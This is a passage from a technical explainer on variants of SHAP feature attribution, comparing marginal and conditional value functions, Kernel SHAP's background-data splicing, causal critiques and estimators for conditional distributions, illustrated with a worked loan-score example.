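# Variants of SHAP that change how missing features and baselines are defined

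## What SHAP computes and where its assumptions enter

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) explains individual predictions of a machine-learning model by dividing each prediction among the model's input features. A bank can use it to see how much of an applicant's loan score came from income and how much from savings. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the method on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among people who earned it together. Google Scholar listed more than 29,000 citations of their paper by October 2025, according to van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*.

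The Shapley value requires a payoff for every subset of the group. For a model, this means a prediction for every subset of features, but most models cannot run with inputs missing, so SHAP has to substitute something for the missing values. Its variants differ mostly in what they substitute, and two of them can explain the same applicant's score differently.

### Feature attribution

Methods that divide a prediction in this way are called feature attribution methods. Given a model f and an explained input x, the single case whose prediction someone wants to understand, they assign each feature one number, its attribution.

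A linear model's prediction is a constant plus one term per feature, βᵢxᵢ. Using each term as that feature's attribution implicitly compares the feature with a value of zero, as Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*. If one of the features is age, every applicant's age then gets a large attribution, although no applicant is aged zero. More complex models, such as deep networks and large ensembles of decision trees, do not have a separate term for each feature.

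### The Shapley value

Chen and colleagues introduce the Shapley value with a company whose profit on any day depends on which employees come in. Write v(S) for the profit when the group S works. Game theorists call such a group a coalition. The Shapley value pays employee i a weighted average of what i would add to each coalition:

φᵢ = Σ ( |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

Here n is the number of employees, and the sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain i, including the empty one.

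The weights make sense if one imagines the employees arriving one at a time, with all n! orders equally likely. Each employee gets credit for the change in profit when they arrive, and their Shapley value is that credit averaged over all the orders. The weight on S is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. *Explaining Individual Predictions When Features Are Dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) gives the weights for three players as 1/3 for arriving first, 1/6 for each of the two cases in which one other player is already there, and 1/3 for arriving last.

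Lundberg and Lee used a small game of this kind to compare the formula with people's intuitions. Three men answer questions, and together they win $1 for each correct answer by the best of them. The first man gets five right, the second four and the third none, so they win $5. In half of the orders the first man arrives before the second and adds $5; in the other half he adds $1, so his average is $3. The second man adds $4 if he comes before the first and nothing if he comes after, so his average is $2. The third man gets nothing. Lundberg and Lee gave the problem to 52 people recruited online, and in this and a similar test the most common answers agreed much better with the Shapley values than with the results of other attribution methods. The game is an easy case for the formula, though, because a man's absence clearly means that the others play without his answers.

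Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that his formula is the only one with four properties:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the value of the full group minus the value of the empty one.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition receive the same share.
- Dummy player: a player who never changes the value of any coalition receives zero.
- Linearity: adding two games together adds the shares, and multiplying a game by a constant multiplies them.

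Efficiency means that the attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the base value v(∅). Linearity means that the attributions for a weighted average of several models are the same weighted average of each model's attributions.

Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness theorem uses somewhat different conditions, chiefly consistency: if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every coalition, its attribution must not fall. They held that consistency made symmetry redundant, but Van Batenburg found a counterexample. A rule that removes features in one fixed order and credits each with the resulting drop in the prediction is consistent, and its attributions add up correctly. Suppose the prediction is 3 when two features are both known, 1 when only one is known and 0 when neither is. The rule gives 2 to the feature removed first and 1 to the other, while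 the Shapley value gives each 1.5 because they are interchangeable. The theorem therefore needs symmetry as a separate condition. Van Batenburg also showed that the weights printed in the 2017 theorem do not match the coalitions it sums over; in one example, the resulting attributions add up to 1 instead of 2. Both errors can be fixed, and neither appears in Shapley's original result.

### Uniqueness depends on the value function

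A more serious limit on the theorem is that it applies only once the analyst has chosen a value function v, where v(S) is what the model predicts when only the features in the coalition S are known. The formula requires v(S) for every coalition, but the model returns predictions only for complete lists of feature values. Lundberg and Lee state that their result holds "for a given simplified input mapping", where the mapping is the rule that turns a set of known features into something the model can process.

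Even with one feature, the attribution depends on how a missing value is defined. Let f = 2x and let the explained input be x = 3, so the prediction is 6. If a missing x is replaced by zero, the base value is 0 and the attribution is 6. If it is replaced by the population average, say 2, the base value is 4 and the attribution is 2. Both attributions are Shapley values and satisfy all four properties.

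Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) concluded in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that this variety makes the uniqueness result "meaningless" as a reason to prefer any one method. In their view, Lundberg and Lee's appeal to Shapley's axioms justified the formula but not their choice of value function v. That seems logically right, because the theorem rules out other ways of dividing up a given v but cannot help anyone choose between two candidates for v.

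The dummy condition also becomes ambiguous. Shapley's theorem guarantees that a feature receives zero if it never changes v. Many users instead expect a feature to receive zero if it never changes the model's output f, and from here on "dummy property" refers to this second requirement. Whether it holds depends on how the analyst built v from f. Chen and colleagues warn against confusing the two requirements, because every version of SHAP satisfies Shapley's axioms for its own value function, but only some versions satisfy the corresponding statements about the model.

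### The 2017 definition and its two approximations

Lundberg and Lee did choose a value function, and they set it out in four numbered lines. Let z be a case drawn at random from the data, z_S its values for the known features and z_R its values for the rest. In slightly simplified notation the lines are:

Equation 9: v(S) = E[ f(z) | z_S ]

Equation 10: v(S) = the average of f(z) over z_R, with z_R drawn given z_S

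Equation 11: v(S) ≈ the average of f(z) over z_R, with z_R drawn regardless of z_S

Equation 12: v(S) ≈ f( z_S, E[z_R] )

Equation 9 defines v(S). If income is the only known feature, v(S) is the average prediction for people with exactly the applicant's income. Aas and colleagues justify using this average on the grounds that it has the smallest expected squared error of any estimate of the full prediction from the known features. Equation 10 describes how to get the same quantity by holding the known features fixed and letting the missing ones vary as they do among people who share those known values.

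The first approximation, in equation 11, draws the missing features from their distribution in the whole population, regardless of the known features' values. This changes nothing if the known and missing features are independent, and Lundberg and Lee label the step "assume feature independence". The missing features can still depend on each other because they are drawn together from the same case. Chen and colleagues note a stricter scheme that takes each missing feature from a separate draw.

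Equation 12 also replaces the missing features with their averages, so the model needs to run only once. This is exact for a linear model, since the average of the outputs equals the output at the average. For other models it can be badly wrong. If f(x) = x² and x is −1 or 1 with equal probability, the average output is 1 and the output at the average is 0.

In 2017, the conditional average was the quantity to compute, and independence and linearity were optional assumptions that made it easier to compute. Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026) report in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* that recent papers and the most popular software now mostly take equation 11 as the value function itself, partly because of a causal argument in its favour. The version that uses equation 10 is now called conditional SHAP, and the version that uses equation 11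 is called marginal SHAP, or "interventional" SHAP in software and many papers.

What counts as an error depends on which equation is the target. Aas and colleagues target equation 9, so for them the independence assumption can make an explanation "very wrong" when features are strongly related, as they usually are in observational data. For someone who targets equation 11, the same numbers contain no error. Much of the dispute over SHAP is about which target to choose, and a more accurate calculation cannot settle that.

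### How Kernel SHAP fills in missing features

Kernel SHAP is the algorithm from the 2017 paper that works with any model. Aas and colleagues separate it into two largely independent parts.

One part deals with the number of coalitions. With n features there are 2ⁿ of them, more than a billion for 30 features. Lundberg and Lee showed that the Shapley values are also the solution of a weighted regression: find the numbers φ₀, φ₁, ..., φₙ for which φ₀ plus the attributions of the features in S comes as close as possible to v(S), over all coalitions at once. The weight on a coalition is

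(n − 1) / ( C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|) )

where C(n, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. Very small and very large coalitions count most. With ten features, a coalition of one carries 70 times the weight of a coalition of five. For the empty and the full coalition the weight is infinite, which forces the attributions to start at the base value and end at the prediction. Because most coalitions have so little weight, the algorithm can work from a sample of them and still get close.

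The other part produces v(S), and here equation 11 comes in. The user supplies a background dataset, often rows from the training data. For each coalition the algorithm copies a background row, overwrites the known features with the values from the explained input, and runs the model on the result. It repeats this for every background row and averages the outputs:

v(S) = (1/K) × Σ f( x_S, rowₖ_R ), summed over K background rows

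Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, call the combined row a "spliced data point". The SHAP documentation says the procedure simulates missing values for models that cannot accept them. It also notes that if the background dataset is a single row of zeros, "missing" means "equal to zero". For small problems the documentation allows the whole training set as background, and for larger ones it suggests a single reference row or a summary of the data by clustering. This choice affects the quantity being attributed as well as the computing time.

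Splicing ignores whether the combined feature values are likely to occur together. It may pair a high income from the explained input with very low savings from a background row, even if that combination is rare in the data. One long-running objection to marginal SHAP is that it relies on such off-distribution inputs.

Since the regression accepts any v(S), a variant can keep the regression and replace the splicing. Aas and colleagues extended Kernel SHAP to dependent features this way, using estimates of the conditional distribution. Other algorithms fill in missing features differently. One version of Tree SHAP, a fast method for models built from decision trees, accounts for only some of the dependence between features.

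### A loan score with one unused feature

A small example makes the differences easier to follow. A bank's model computes a loan score

f = 2 × income

and it also receives the applicant's savings, which it does not use. Both features are standardised, so each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 among applicants. They are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.8: people with high incomes tend to have high savings. The explained input is an applicant with income = 1 and savings = 1, one standard deviation above average on both. The score is 2.

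With a large sample of applicants as background, splicing gives these values:

| Known features | Input to the model | v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| none | income and savings both from background rows | 0 |
| income | income = 1, savings from background rows | 2 |
| savings | income from background rows, savings = 1 | 0 |
| both | income = 1, savings = 1 | 2 |

The features can arrive in two orders. If income comes first, it raises the value from 0 to 2, and savings then adds nothing. If savings comes first, the value stays at 0, and income then adds 2. Averaging over the two orders gives the standard attributions of 2 for income and 0 for savings, from a base value of 0.

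Under equation 11, a feature's attribution in a linear model simplifies to its coefficient times the difference between its value and its mean, here 2 × (1 − 0) for income and 0 × (1 − 0) for savings. Lundberg and Lee give this formula, but they use the model's constant term as the base value, which is correct only when the feature means are all zero or their contributions cancel out. Aas and colleagues give the general base value, the model's output at the feature means. Both base values are 0 in this example.

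The calculation does not use the correlation of 0.8, so the answer would be (2, 0) whether income and savings were unrelated or almost perfectly correlated.

### Four choices that variants change

The most obvious change is to the distribution of the missing features. When savings is known and income is not, the bank can draw incomes from all applicants (the marginal distribution) or only from applicants with similar savings (the conditional distribution). The marginal and conditional value functions are the same when the features are independent, but generally differ otherwise. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe the value function as often the most consequential modelling choice in Shapley-based attribution.

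The user must also choose which group to compare the applicant with, even when the features are independent. The background rows could come from all applicants, from approved applicants or from a single typical customer, and the attributions explain how the applicant's score differs from that group's scores. *The Explanation Game* (2019) traces the disagreements among existing methods to their different reference distributions, and it argues that users should have to state the reference instead of inheriting it as an implementation detail.

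Causal knowledge can also inform how missing features are filled in. Income and savings may be correlated because income affects savings or because a third factor, such as age, affects both, and these explanations have different implications for what can be inferred about income from a known value of savings. Causal Shapley values use a causal graph, a diagram of which features affect which, to sample the missing features as they would behave if someone set the known ones from outside. The user has to provide the causal knowledge. In *shapr* (2025), which describes a software package for R and Python, the user must specify at least a partial causal ordering of the features and which groups of features share hidden causes.

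These three choices all change v. The fourth and last changes the formula, by giving some orders of arrival more weight than others. Frye and colleagues use it to put causes before their effects, so if age affects education, only the orders in which age arrives before education count. The result still satisfies efficiency, linearity and the dummy-player condition, but not symmetry. Van Batenburg's counterexample is the extreme case, which puts all the weight on a single order. *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2026) instead makes precedence a matter of degree, so that orders that violate it become less likely but are not ruled out.

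In the loan example, reweighting the orders does not change the attributions as long as splicing supplies the missing values. Income adds 2 whether it comes first or second, so every weighting gives (2, 0).

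## Marginal SHAP: missing features drawn without regard to the known ones

Lundberg and Lee offered equation 11 as an approximation for features that are close to independent. Other researchers have since defended it as the right definition even when features depend strongly on one another. In their view, savings correctly gets 0 in the loan example because the model does not use it.

### Drawing the missing features together

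Written as an expectation, equation 11 is

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ]

where x_S holds the known values and X_R holds the missing features of one person chosen at random from the background distribution. If the bank's model also used debts and only income were known, savings and debts would come as a pair from that person's record and keep their relationship with each other.

Drawing each missing feature separately would break that relationship too. Sundararajan and Najmi attribute this scheme to a 2016 paper by Datta, Sen and Zick, and use a small example to show that it gives different results. Let f = x₁ × x₂, where both features are 0 in half the cases and both are 1 in the other half. The explained input is (1, 1), so the prediction is 1.

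| Known features | v(S), missing features drawn together | v(S), missing features drawn separately |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| x₁ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The schemes differ only in the first row, where two features are missing at once. In real cases, x₁ = x₂ = 1 half the time, but separate draws produce that combination only a quarter of the time. Each feature's attribution is 0.25 with joint draws and 0.375 with separate ones.

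The difference between joint and separate draws may be small in practice. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) compared eight Shapley variants on five datasets, including credit and fraud data. Attributions from joint and separate draws largely agreed and scored almost the same on tests of how well they track the model. The 37 reviewers, some of them professional fraud analysts, were somewhat more likely to rate the separate-draw explanations as clear (an odds ratio of 1.52, against 1.18 for joint draws). That gap could be due to chance, given standard errors of 0.19 and 0.14.

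Sundararajan and Najmi also point out that marginal SHAP equals the average of the attributions obtained by using each background row in turn as the only reference. Averaging preserves some properties that hold for each individual reference, including the dummy property and demand monotonicity. Demand monotonicity means that if a model's output never falls when a feature rises, raising that feature's value in the explained input never lowers its attribution. Conditional SHAP can violate both properties when features are dependent.

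### Setting an input and observing a feature

The most influential argument for marginal SHAP comes from *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019). The argument rests on the difference between observing that a variable has some value and setting it to that value.

Suppose a hidden factor influences X₁, X₂ and X₃, and these three determine an outcome Y. People with a high X₁ also tend to have unusual values of X₂ and X₃, so their average outcome reflects all three variables. To isolate the effect of X₁, we would have to set it to the same value for everyone without changing X₂ or X₃. In Judea Pearl's theory of causation, this intervention is written do(X₁ = x₁). In this example, the average outcome after the intervention is the average of E[Y | x₁, X₂, X₃], with X₂ and X₃ drawn from their joint distribution in the whole population. Equation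 11 has the same form.

Setting someone's real income might well change their savings, however, and then it would be wrong to draw savings from the whole population. Janzing and colleagues avoid this problem by distinguishing a person's real features from the values fed to the algorithm. Normally the two match, because the bank copies the applicant's income into the income field. But a clerk could type a different number into that field, and the savings field would still contain the applicant's real savings. This is true whatever the economic relationship between income and savings. Therefore

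E[ output | do(inputs in S = x_S) ] = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ]

and marginal SHAP measures the effect of interventions on the model's inputs. The only causal fact the argument needs is that a program's inputs determine its output. The analyst does not need a causal graph of the real features, and it does not matter whether the predicted quantity is a cause or an effect of them.

On this view, equation 11 is the right definition, but Lundberg and Lee's theoretical justification for it is wrong. Janzing and colleagues therefore think that Aas and colleagues improved the approximation of the wrong quantity.

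The derivation seems sound as an account of the program. Sarpong and Commey call marginal SHAP the natural choice for debugging, but note that it assumes one can intervene on the features independently. This is always possible with fields in a computer program, but may not be possible with a person's actual income and savings.

### Two features that are always equal

Janzing and colleagues illustrate their position with two binary features that always have the same value, 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model is f = x₁ and ignores x₂. For the explained input (1, 1), the two value functions are:

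| Known features | v(S), marginal | v(S), conditional |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0.5 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

Marginal SHAP gives 0.5 to x₁ and 0 to x₂, while conditional SHAP gives 0.25 to each. The two methods differ in the third row. If x₂ is 1, x₁ must be 1 too, so the conditional expectation rises to 1 even though the model never uses x₂. Janzing and colleagues worry that a user could conclude from x₂'s nonzero attribution that the model depends on it.

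The example also shows how closely marginal SHAP follows a model's computation. A second model, f = x₂, would make the same prediction for every case that can occur, but its marginal attributions would be reversed, with 0 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂. An auditor needs that distinction to find out which fields a program uses, but a scientist who only wants to know which measurements carry information about an outcome may not need it. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) divide the uses in roughly this way in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, preferring marginal SHAP for explaining loan decisions and conditional SHAP for finding genes that matter to a disease.

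### The formula for linear models

The loan example used the formula for a linear model, a feature's coefficient times its distance from the mean. It holds because, when feature i becomes known, only its own term in v(S) changes, from βᵢμᵢ to βᵢxᵢ, where μᵢ is the feature's mean in the background distribution. The change is the same whichever features are already known, so every order of arrival gives

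φᵢ = βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ)

Aas and colleagues derived this formula for independent features. Under the marginal definition, it also holds for dependent features because the calculation doesn't use correlations. For the same reason, drawing the missing features jointly or separately gives the same result in a linear model.

According to the formula, a feature with a large coefficient gets an attribution of zero when its value is average. Sundararajan and Najmi object to a related consequence. Let f = x₁ + x₂, where each feature is independently either 1 or 2, and let the explained input be (2, 2). If x₁ equals 2 in 90% of cases and x₂ in only 10%, their attributions are 0.1 and 0.9. Sundararajan and Najmi count this as a failure of symmetry because the two features have the same role in the model. Janzing and colleagues reply that the attributions explain why the prediction differs from the average,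 and the rarer value contributes more to that difference. Their reply is persuasive if the user wants a comparison with the average. The objection also applies to conditional SHAP, which gives the same attributions when features are independent.

### Experiments with a disputed ground truth

Janzing and colleagues also compared the two definitions numerically using linear models. In one set of experiments, they simulated normally distributed features with random covariances. With three features, they set the first coefficient to 0, drew the other two at random, and repeated the whole procedure 1,000 times. With ten features, they set three coefficients to 0.

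Janzing and colleagues also ran an experiment on an existing dataset of real smartphone sensor readings for recognising human activities, with 561 features and 10,299 samples. In each of 1,000 runs, they picked four features at random and trained a linear model to predict one from the other three. They then computed marginal attributions with the SHAP package and conditional ones with software based on the methods of Aas and colleagues.

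The marginal attributions were closer to the ground truth in all these experiments, but the ground truth was βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), the formula for marginal SHAP in a linear model. The only error they could have therefore came from the difference between the mean of the background rows and the mean used in the ground truth. With 1,000 simulated rows, that difference is typically about 3% of a feature's standard deviation. For a feature with a coefficient of 0 there is no error, which explains why Janzing and colleagues found the marginal results most precise for those features. The conditional attributions would have differed from the ground truth even with a perfect estimate of the conditional distribution.

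Using βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ) as the ground truth for each feature in a linear model has some appeal of its own, because these terms sum exactly to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. But crediting each feature with only its own term assumes that a feature should get no credit for what it reveals about other features, which is the point in dispute.

Aas and colleagues instead treated exact conditional Shapley values as the true ones, and got the opposite ranking. They wrote that explanations generally have no ground truth. In one of their simulations, a linear model used three normally distributed features with equal pairwise correlations. The original Kernel SHAP, which uses equation 11, did worse than every conditional method they tried once the correlation exceeded 0.05. Each team scored the methods against its own definition, so neither set of experiments can show which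 definition is better, and the case for marginal SHAP has to rest on the argument about interventions.

### The limits of "interventional"

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, accept that an explanation should be about interventions but reject the separation of inputs from real features. Their example is a model that predicts bicycle rentals from temperature and ignores the season. Marginal SHAP gives the same explanation for a 13-degree day in autumn as for one in winter, although 13 degrees is cool for autumn and warm for winter. The season affects rentals only through temperature, which marginal SHAP misses because it counts only direct effects. Heskes and colleagues think this is far from how people assign causes, since a root cause gets no credit if it works through something else.

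This does not refute the derivation by Janzing and colleagues, because typing a different season into the program would leave its prediction unchanged. But the derivation covers only the effect of changing the program's inputs, which is narrower than what many users mean by a causal explanation.

The word "interventional" can also suggest that the attributions describe effects on the real outcome. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024) give the standard counterexample in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*: a model can predict more drownings when its input for ice cream sales is raised, but ice cream does not cause drowning. They studied a simpler quantity than SHAP, the average change in a model's prediction when one feature changes and the others stay fixed. They proved that it is nonzero exactly for the direct causes of the outcome if several conditions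 hold, mainly that the data omit no relevant variables, that no feature is a consequence of the outcome, and that the model has learned the true conditional probabilities. We can rarely be sure that real data meet these conditions, so although a large marginal attribution for income shows that income affects the bank's score, it does not show that raising someone's income would make them more likely to repay.

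### A causal argument against conditional averaging

Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, extends the argument of Janzing and colleagues into an attack on conditional SHAP. For a linear model with two standardised features whose correlation is ρ, the conditional attribution of the first feature is

φ₁ = β₁x₁ + (ρ/2)(β₂x₁ − β₁x₂)

The first term is the marginal attribution, and Rozenfeld finds the second hard to interpret. If the model ignores the first feature (β₁ = 0), that feature still gets an attribution of ρβ₂x₁/2. In the loan example, savings would get an attribution of 0.8.

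Rozenfeld explains the extra term by comparing two causal graphs. If the first feature influences the second, a method that adds causes before their effects credits the first feature with v({1}) − v(∅) and the second with v({1, 2}) − v({1}). If the second influences the first, the method credits the second feature with v({2}) − v(∅) and the first with v({1, 2}) − v({2}). The average of these two sets of attributions equals conditional SHAP. On this reading, conditional SHAP assumes each causal direction in turn and averages the results, even if neither feature affects the other and their correlation comes entirely from a common cause. Rozenfeld concludes that conditional SHAP confuses correlation with causation and is "fundamentally flawed".

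Marginal SHAP can produce inputs outside the data distribution, such as a child under 16 with a driving licence. Rozenfeld regards this as a practical problem that comes from sparse data or from models that extrapolate badly, and that analysts can often reduce.

The algebra is correct, but the Shapley value for two players is always an average over two orders of arrival. The phantom arrows appear only if one interprets each order as a causal graph. Someone can use conditional SHAP to measure how much each value helps to predict the score without believing that savings cause income, or the reverse. Rozenfeld's objection therefore depends on a premise stated near the end of the paper, that explaining a prediction is ultimately a matter of causality. Aas and colleagues want the best estimate of the prediction from partial information, so they don't need to accept that premise.

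### How marginal SHAP became the standard

SHAP's developers changed their position within a few years. In May 2019, *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) described a version of Tree SHAP that estimated conditional expectations by default and offered feature independence as an option. By November, Janzing and colleagues had reported that the developers had changed the tool in line with their criticism. In a GitHub discussion, a co-author of the 2017 paper confirmed that SHAP now used the interventional method by default and referred readers to the paper by Janzing and colleagues.

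According to Whitehouse and colleagues, SHAP's original authors adopted the marginal definition in 2020 because of its causal interpretation. Easier computation probably also contributed, since marginal SHAP needs only a sample of background rows, whereas conditional SHAP needs to estimate, for every coalition, how the missing features are distributed.

The marginal, or interventional, version is now so common that some authors treat it as the original. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) calls the interventional value function the most common one and cites Lundberg and Lee for it, although they defined v(S) as a conditional expectation.

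Tree SHAP does not compute marginal SHAP unless the user supplies background data. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases use the marginal value function by default, but according to the SHAP documentation, the default setting is "auto" and the interventional (marginal) option requires a background dataset. The alternative, "tree_path_dependent", can work without one because it uses the number of training samples that followed each path through the trees.

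## Conditional SHAP: missing features drawn to fit the known ones

Conditional SHAP keeps equation 9, the definition Lundberg and Lee started from, as its value function:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S ]

Unlike in marginal SHAP, the missing features X_R come only from people who share the known values x_S.

In the loan example, f = 2 × income, and savings has a correlation of 0.8 with income. Applicants whose savings are one standard deviation above the mean have incomes that average 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, so their average score is 1.6.

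| Known features | v(S), marginal | v(S), conditional |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| income | 2 | 2 |
| savings | 0 | 1.6 |
| both | 2 | 2 |

Income adds 2 if it is added first but only 0.4 if savings are already known. Savings add 1.6 if they are added first and 0 if income is already known. Averaging over the two orders gives conditional attributions of 1.2 for income and 0.8 for savings, compared with 2 and 0 under marginal SHAP. The model ignores savings, and researchers disagree about whether such a feature should get any credit.

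Now suppose the applicant has the same income but savings of −1. The score is still 2, but the expected score given savings alone is −1.6. Income then adds 2 if it comes first and 3.6 if it comes second, so the attributions are 2.8 for income and −0.8 for savings. Income's attribution is larger than the whole score because income also makes up for the low score expected from savings.

### The formula for two features in a linear model

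The same steps work for any linear model f = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ with standardised, jointly normal features. If their correlation is ρ, the expected value of either feature given the other is ρ times the known value. This gives

v(∅) = 0

v({1}) = β₁x₁ + β₂ρx₁

v({2}) = β₂x₂ + β₁ρx₂

v({1, 2}) = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂

The first feature's attribution is the average of v({1}) − v(∅) and v({1, 2}) − v({2}), which comes to

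φ₁ = β₁x₁ + (ρ/2)(β₂x₁ − β₁x₂)

Rozenfeld found this formula hard to interpret, but the derivation explains its extra term. When feature 1 is added first, its credit includes an extra β₂ρx₁ for what it indicates about feature 2. When it is added second, its credit is reduced by β₁ρx₂, because that much of its contribution was already predicted from feature 2. Feature 2's correction is equal and opposite, so correlation moves credit between the features without changing the total.

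Conditional SHAP may move no credit between two features even if they are strongly correlated. If f = income + savings and the applicant has 1 for both, knowing either feature changes the expected value of the other by the same amount, so both versions of SHAP give (1, 1). As the correlation approaches 1, the features' conditional SHAP values become nearly equal, whatever their coefficients.

With more features, a linear model still needs only the conditional means. Aas and colleagues show that v(S) is then the model's output with each missing feature set to its expected value given the known ones. For normally distributed features this expected value is

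E[X_R | x_S] = μ_R + Σ_RS Σ_SS⁻¹ (x_S − μ_S)

where μ holds the means and Σ the covariances. For nonlinear models with dependent features, Aas and colleagues knew of no general formula of this kind.

### Attributions as measures of information

Aas and colleagues chose the conditional expectation because it is the best estimate of the prediction from partial information. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) built on this in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold* to explain what the attributions mean. In their view, conditional SHAP measures how much a model depends on the information in a feature, while marginal SHAP depends on how the model's formula happens to use the feature.

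In the earlier example of two features that are always equal, marginal SHAP explained two models differently even though they gave the same output in every case that can occur. Conditional SHAP gives such models the same explanation because it runs them only on combinations that can occur. Frye and colleagues worry that a developer could hide a model's dependence on a sensitive attribute, such as sex, from marginal SHAP by rewriting the model to use other features instead.

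They also worked out what happens when a classifier is as good as possible, so that its output f(x) equals the true probability p(y | x) of the outcome y. Averaging over the missing features then gives

v(S) = ∫ p(x_R | x_S) p(y | x_S, x_R) dx_R = p(y | x_S)

by the ordinary rules of probability. The value of a coalition is simply the probability of the outcome given the known features. If the bank's model were a perfect estimate of the probability of repayment, v(savings) would be the repayment rate among applicants with those savings, and a feature would earn credit for how far it moves that probability.

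This is a strong argument for anyone who wants to learn about the outcome. It also means that all perfect models of the same outcome get the same explanation, even if they compute it differently. For an imperfect model, v(S) is the average of the model's predictions, including its mistakes.

Frye and colleagues tested the idea on survey data about drug use. They trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict whether people had ever taken LSD from ten yes-or-no features, such as whether they had taken ecstasy or mushrooms. The forest was right 82.2% of the time, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common answer. With only ten binary features, Frye and colleagues could fill in missing values from real respondents who matched exactly on the known ones, without modeling the conditional distribution.

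They then trained a separate forest on every subset of the features, 1,024 in all, and measured each one's accuracy. Using accuracy as the value function, they calculated how much each feature added on average. The results agreed with the original forest's conditional attributions, averaged over the data, but not with its marginal ones.

The test supports the claim that conditional SHAP measures predictive information, at least on average and for this forest. However, the comparison favored conditional SHAP. A model retrained without a feature can use the remaining correlated features, so its accuracy also measures predictive information. Marginal SHAP is meant to show which inputs the original forest uses, so there is no reason to expect it to match accuracy after retraining.

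### When no two people share a value

Exact matching worked for the drug data because each feature had only two values. It fails with continuous features, and Sundararajan and Najmi base their main practical objection to conditional SHAP on this.

Exact matching starts with all the rows of the training data and goes through the features in some order. At each step, it deletes the rows that differ from the explained input on the next feature and records how the average prediction over the remaining rows changes. That change is the feature's contribution for that order, and averaging its contributions over all orders gives its attribution.

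Suppose the explained input is one of the rows and shares no feature value with any other row. Conditioning on any one feature then excludes every other row, so the average becomes f(x) as soon as the first feature is known, and the remaining features add nothing. Since each feature comes first equally often, all of them get the same attribution, whatever the model is. In the loan example, income and savings would get 1 each. Adding a tiny amount of random noise to the data is enough to produce this result, because it makes every value unique.

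The obvious fix is to accept rows that are close to the explained input instead of identical to it. Sundararajan and Najmi tried this on data from 442 diabetes patients, using a linear model with nonzero coefficients for only three of its ten features. They counted a row as matching if it was within a threshold of 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations of the explained input on every known feature. This gave the features different attributions again, but the results depended on the threshold. The attribution of one blood measurement changed visibly, even though the model did not use it. They saw no clear way to choose the threshold.

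Aas and colleagues use a more gradual version, which also serves as one of their estimators. For each coalition, it works as follows:

1. Measure how far each training row is from the explained input on the known features only, adjusting for their variances and correlations.
2. Give the row the weight exp(−D²/2σ²), where D is the distance and σ is a bandwidth that sets how quickly the weight falls.
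3. Keep the rows with the largest weights, enough to make up, say, 90% of the total.
4. Combine the known values with each row's values for the missing features, run the model and take the weighted average.

In the loan example, changing the bandwidth σ can move the attribution for savings anywhere from 1, an equal share, to 0, the marginal SHAP value. With a very large sample and all rows kept, v(savings) is 1.6/(1 + σ²), so the attribution is 0.8/(1 + σ²). This is 0.79 for σ = 0.1, 0.64 for σ = 0.5 and 0.4 for σ = 1, and it approaches 0 as σ grows further. In a finite sample that includes the applicant, shrinking σ towards zero eventually leaves only the applicant's own row, which raises the attribution to 1.

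Aas and colleagues treat the bandwidth, σ, as something to estimate, because their target is the average over the whole population. A narrow bandwidth makes the estimate of that average noisy, and a wide one makes it biased. They choose σ with a corrected version of Akaike's criterion, a standard way to balance fit against complexity, or fix it at 0.1 to save time. The fixed value did better than the criterion in one of their experiments and worse in another.

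Their reply answers the objection in principle, since unique values in a sample do not make the population average undefined. In practice, the analyst must still make an assumption about how smoothly predictions vary between the observed rows, and that assumption affects each applicant's explanation. Smoothing also works less well as more features become known, because fewer rows are close on all of them. Aas and colleagues therefore tried using it only for coalitions of up to three features, with one of the two methods below for larger ones.

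### Modelling the distribution of the features

An analyst can fit a model of how the features vary together and draw the missing values from it, instead of looking for similar rows.

The simplest choice is a multivariate normal (Gaussian) distribution. The analyst estimates its means and covariances from the training data, then calculates the conditional mean with the formula above and the conditional covariance with a similar one. Next, they draw values for the missing features from the resulting distribution and average the model's outputs. For an applicant with savings of 1, they would draw incomes from a normal distribution with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.6.

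Incomes are usually skewed, and a Gaussian copula allows for this. It replaces each value with the standard normal value at the same percentile, so an income higher than 84% of the others becomes about 1. It then draws the missing values as in the Gaussian method and converts them back to the original scale. This reproduces each feature's distribution but still assumes that the dependence between features is Gaussian.

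More flexible methods also learn the dependence between features. One uses a decision tree to sort training rows into groups by the known features, then draws the missing values from the group that the explained input falls into. This handles categories such as occupation, which the Gaussian methods cannot use directly, but it needs a new tree for every coalition.

Frye and colleagues instead train a single generative model for all coalitions, based on a variational autoencoder. It has three neural networks:

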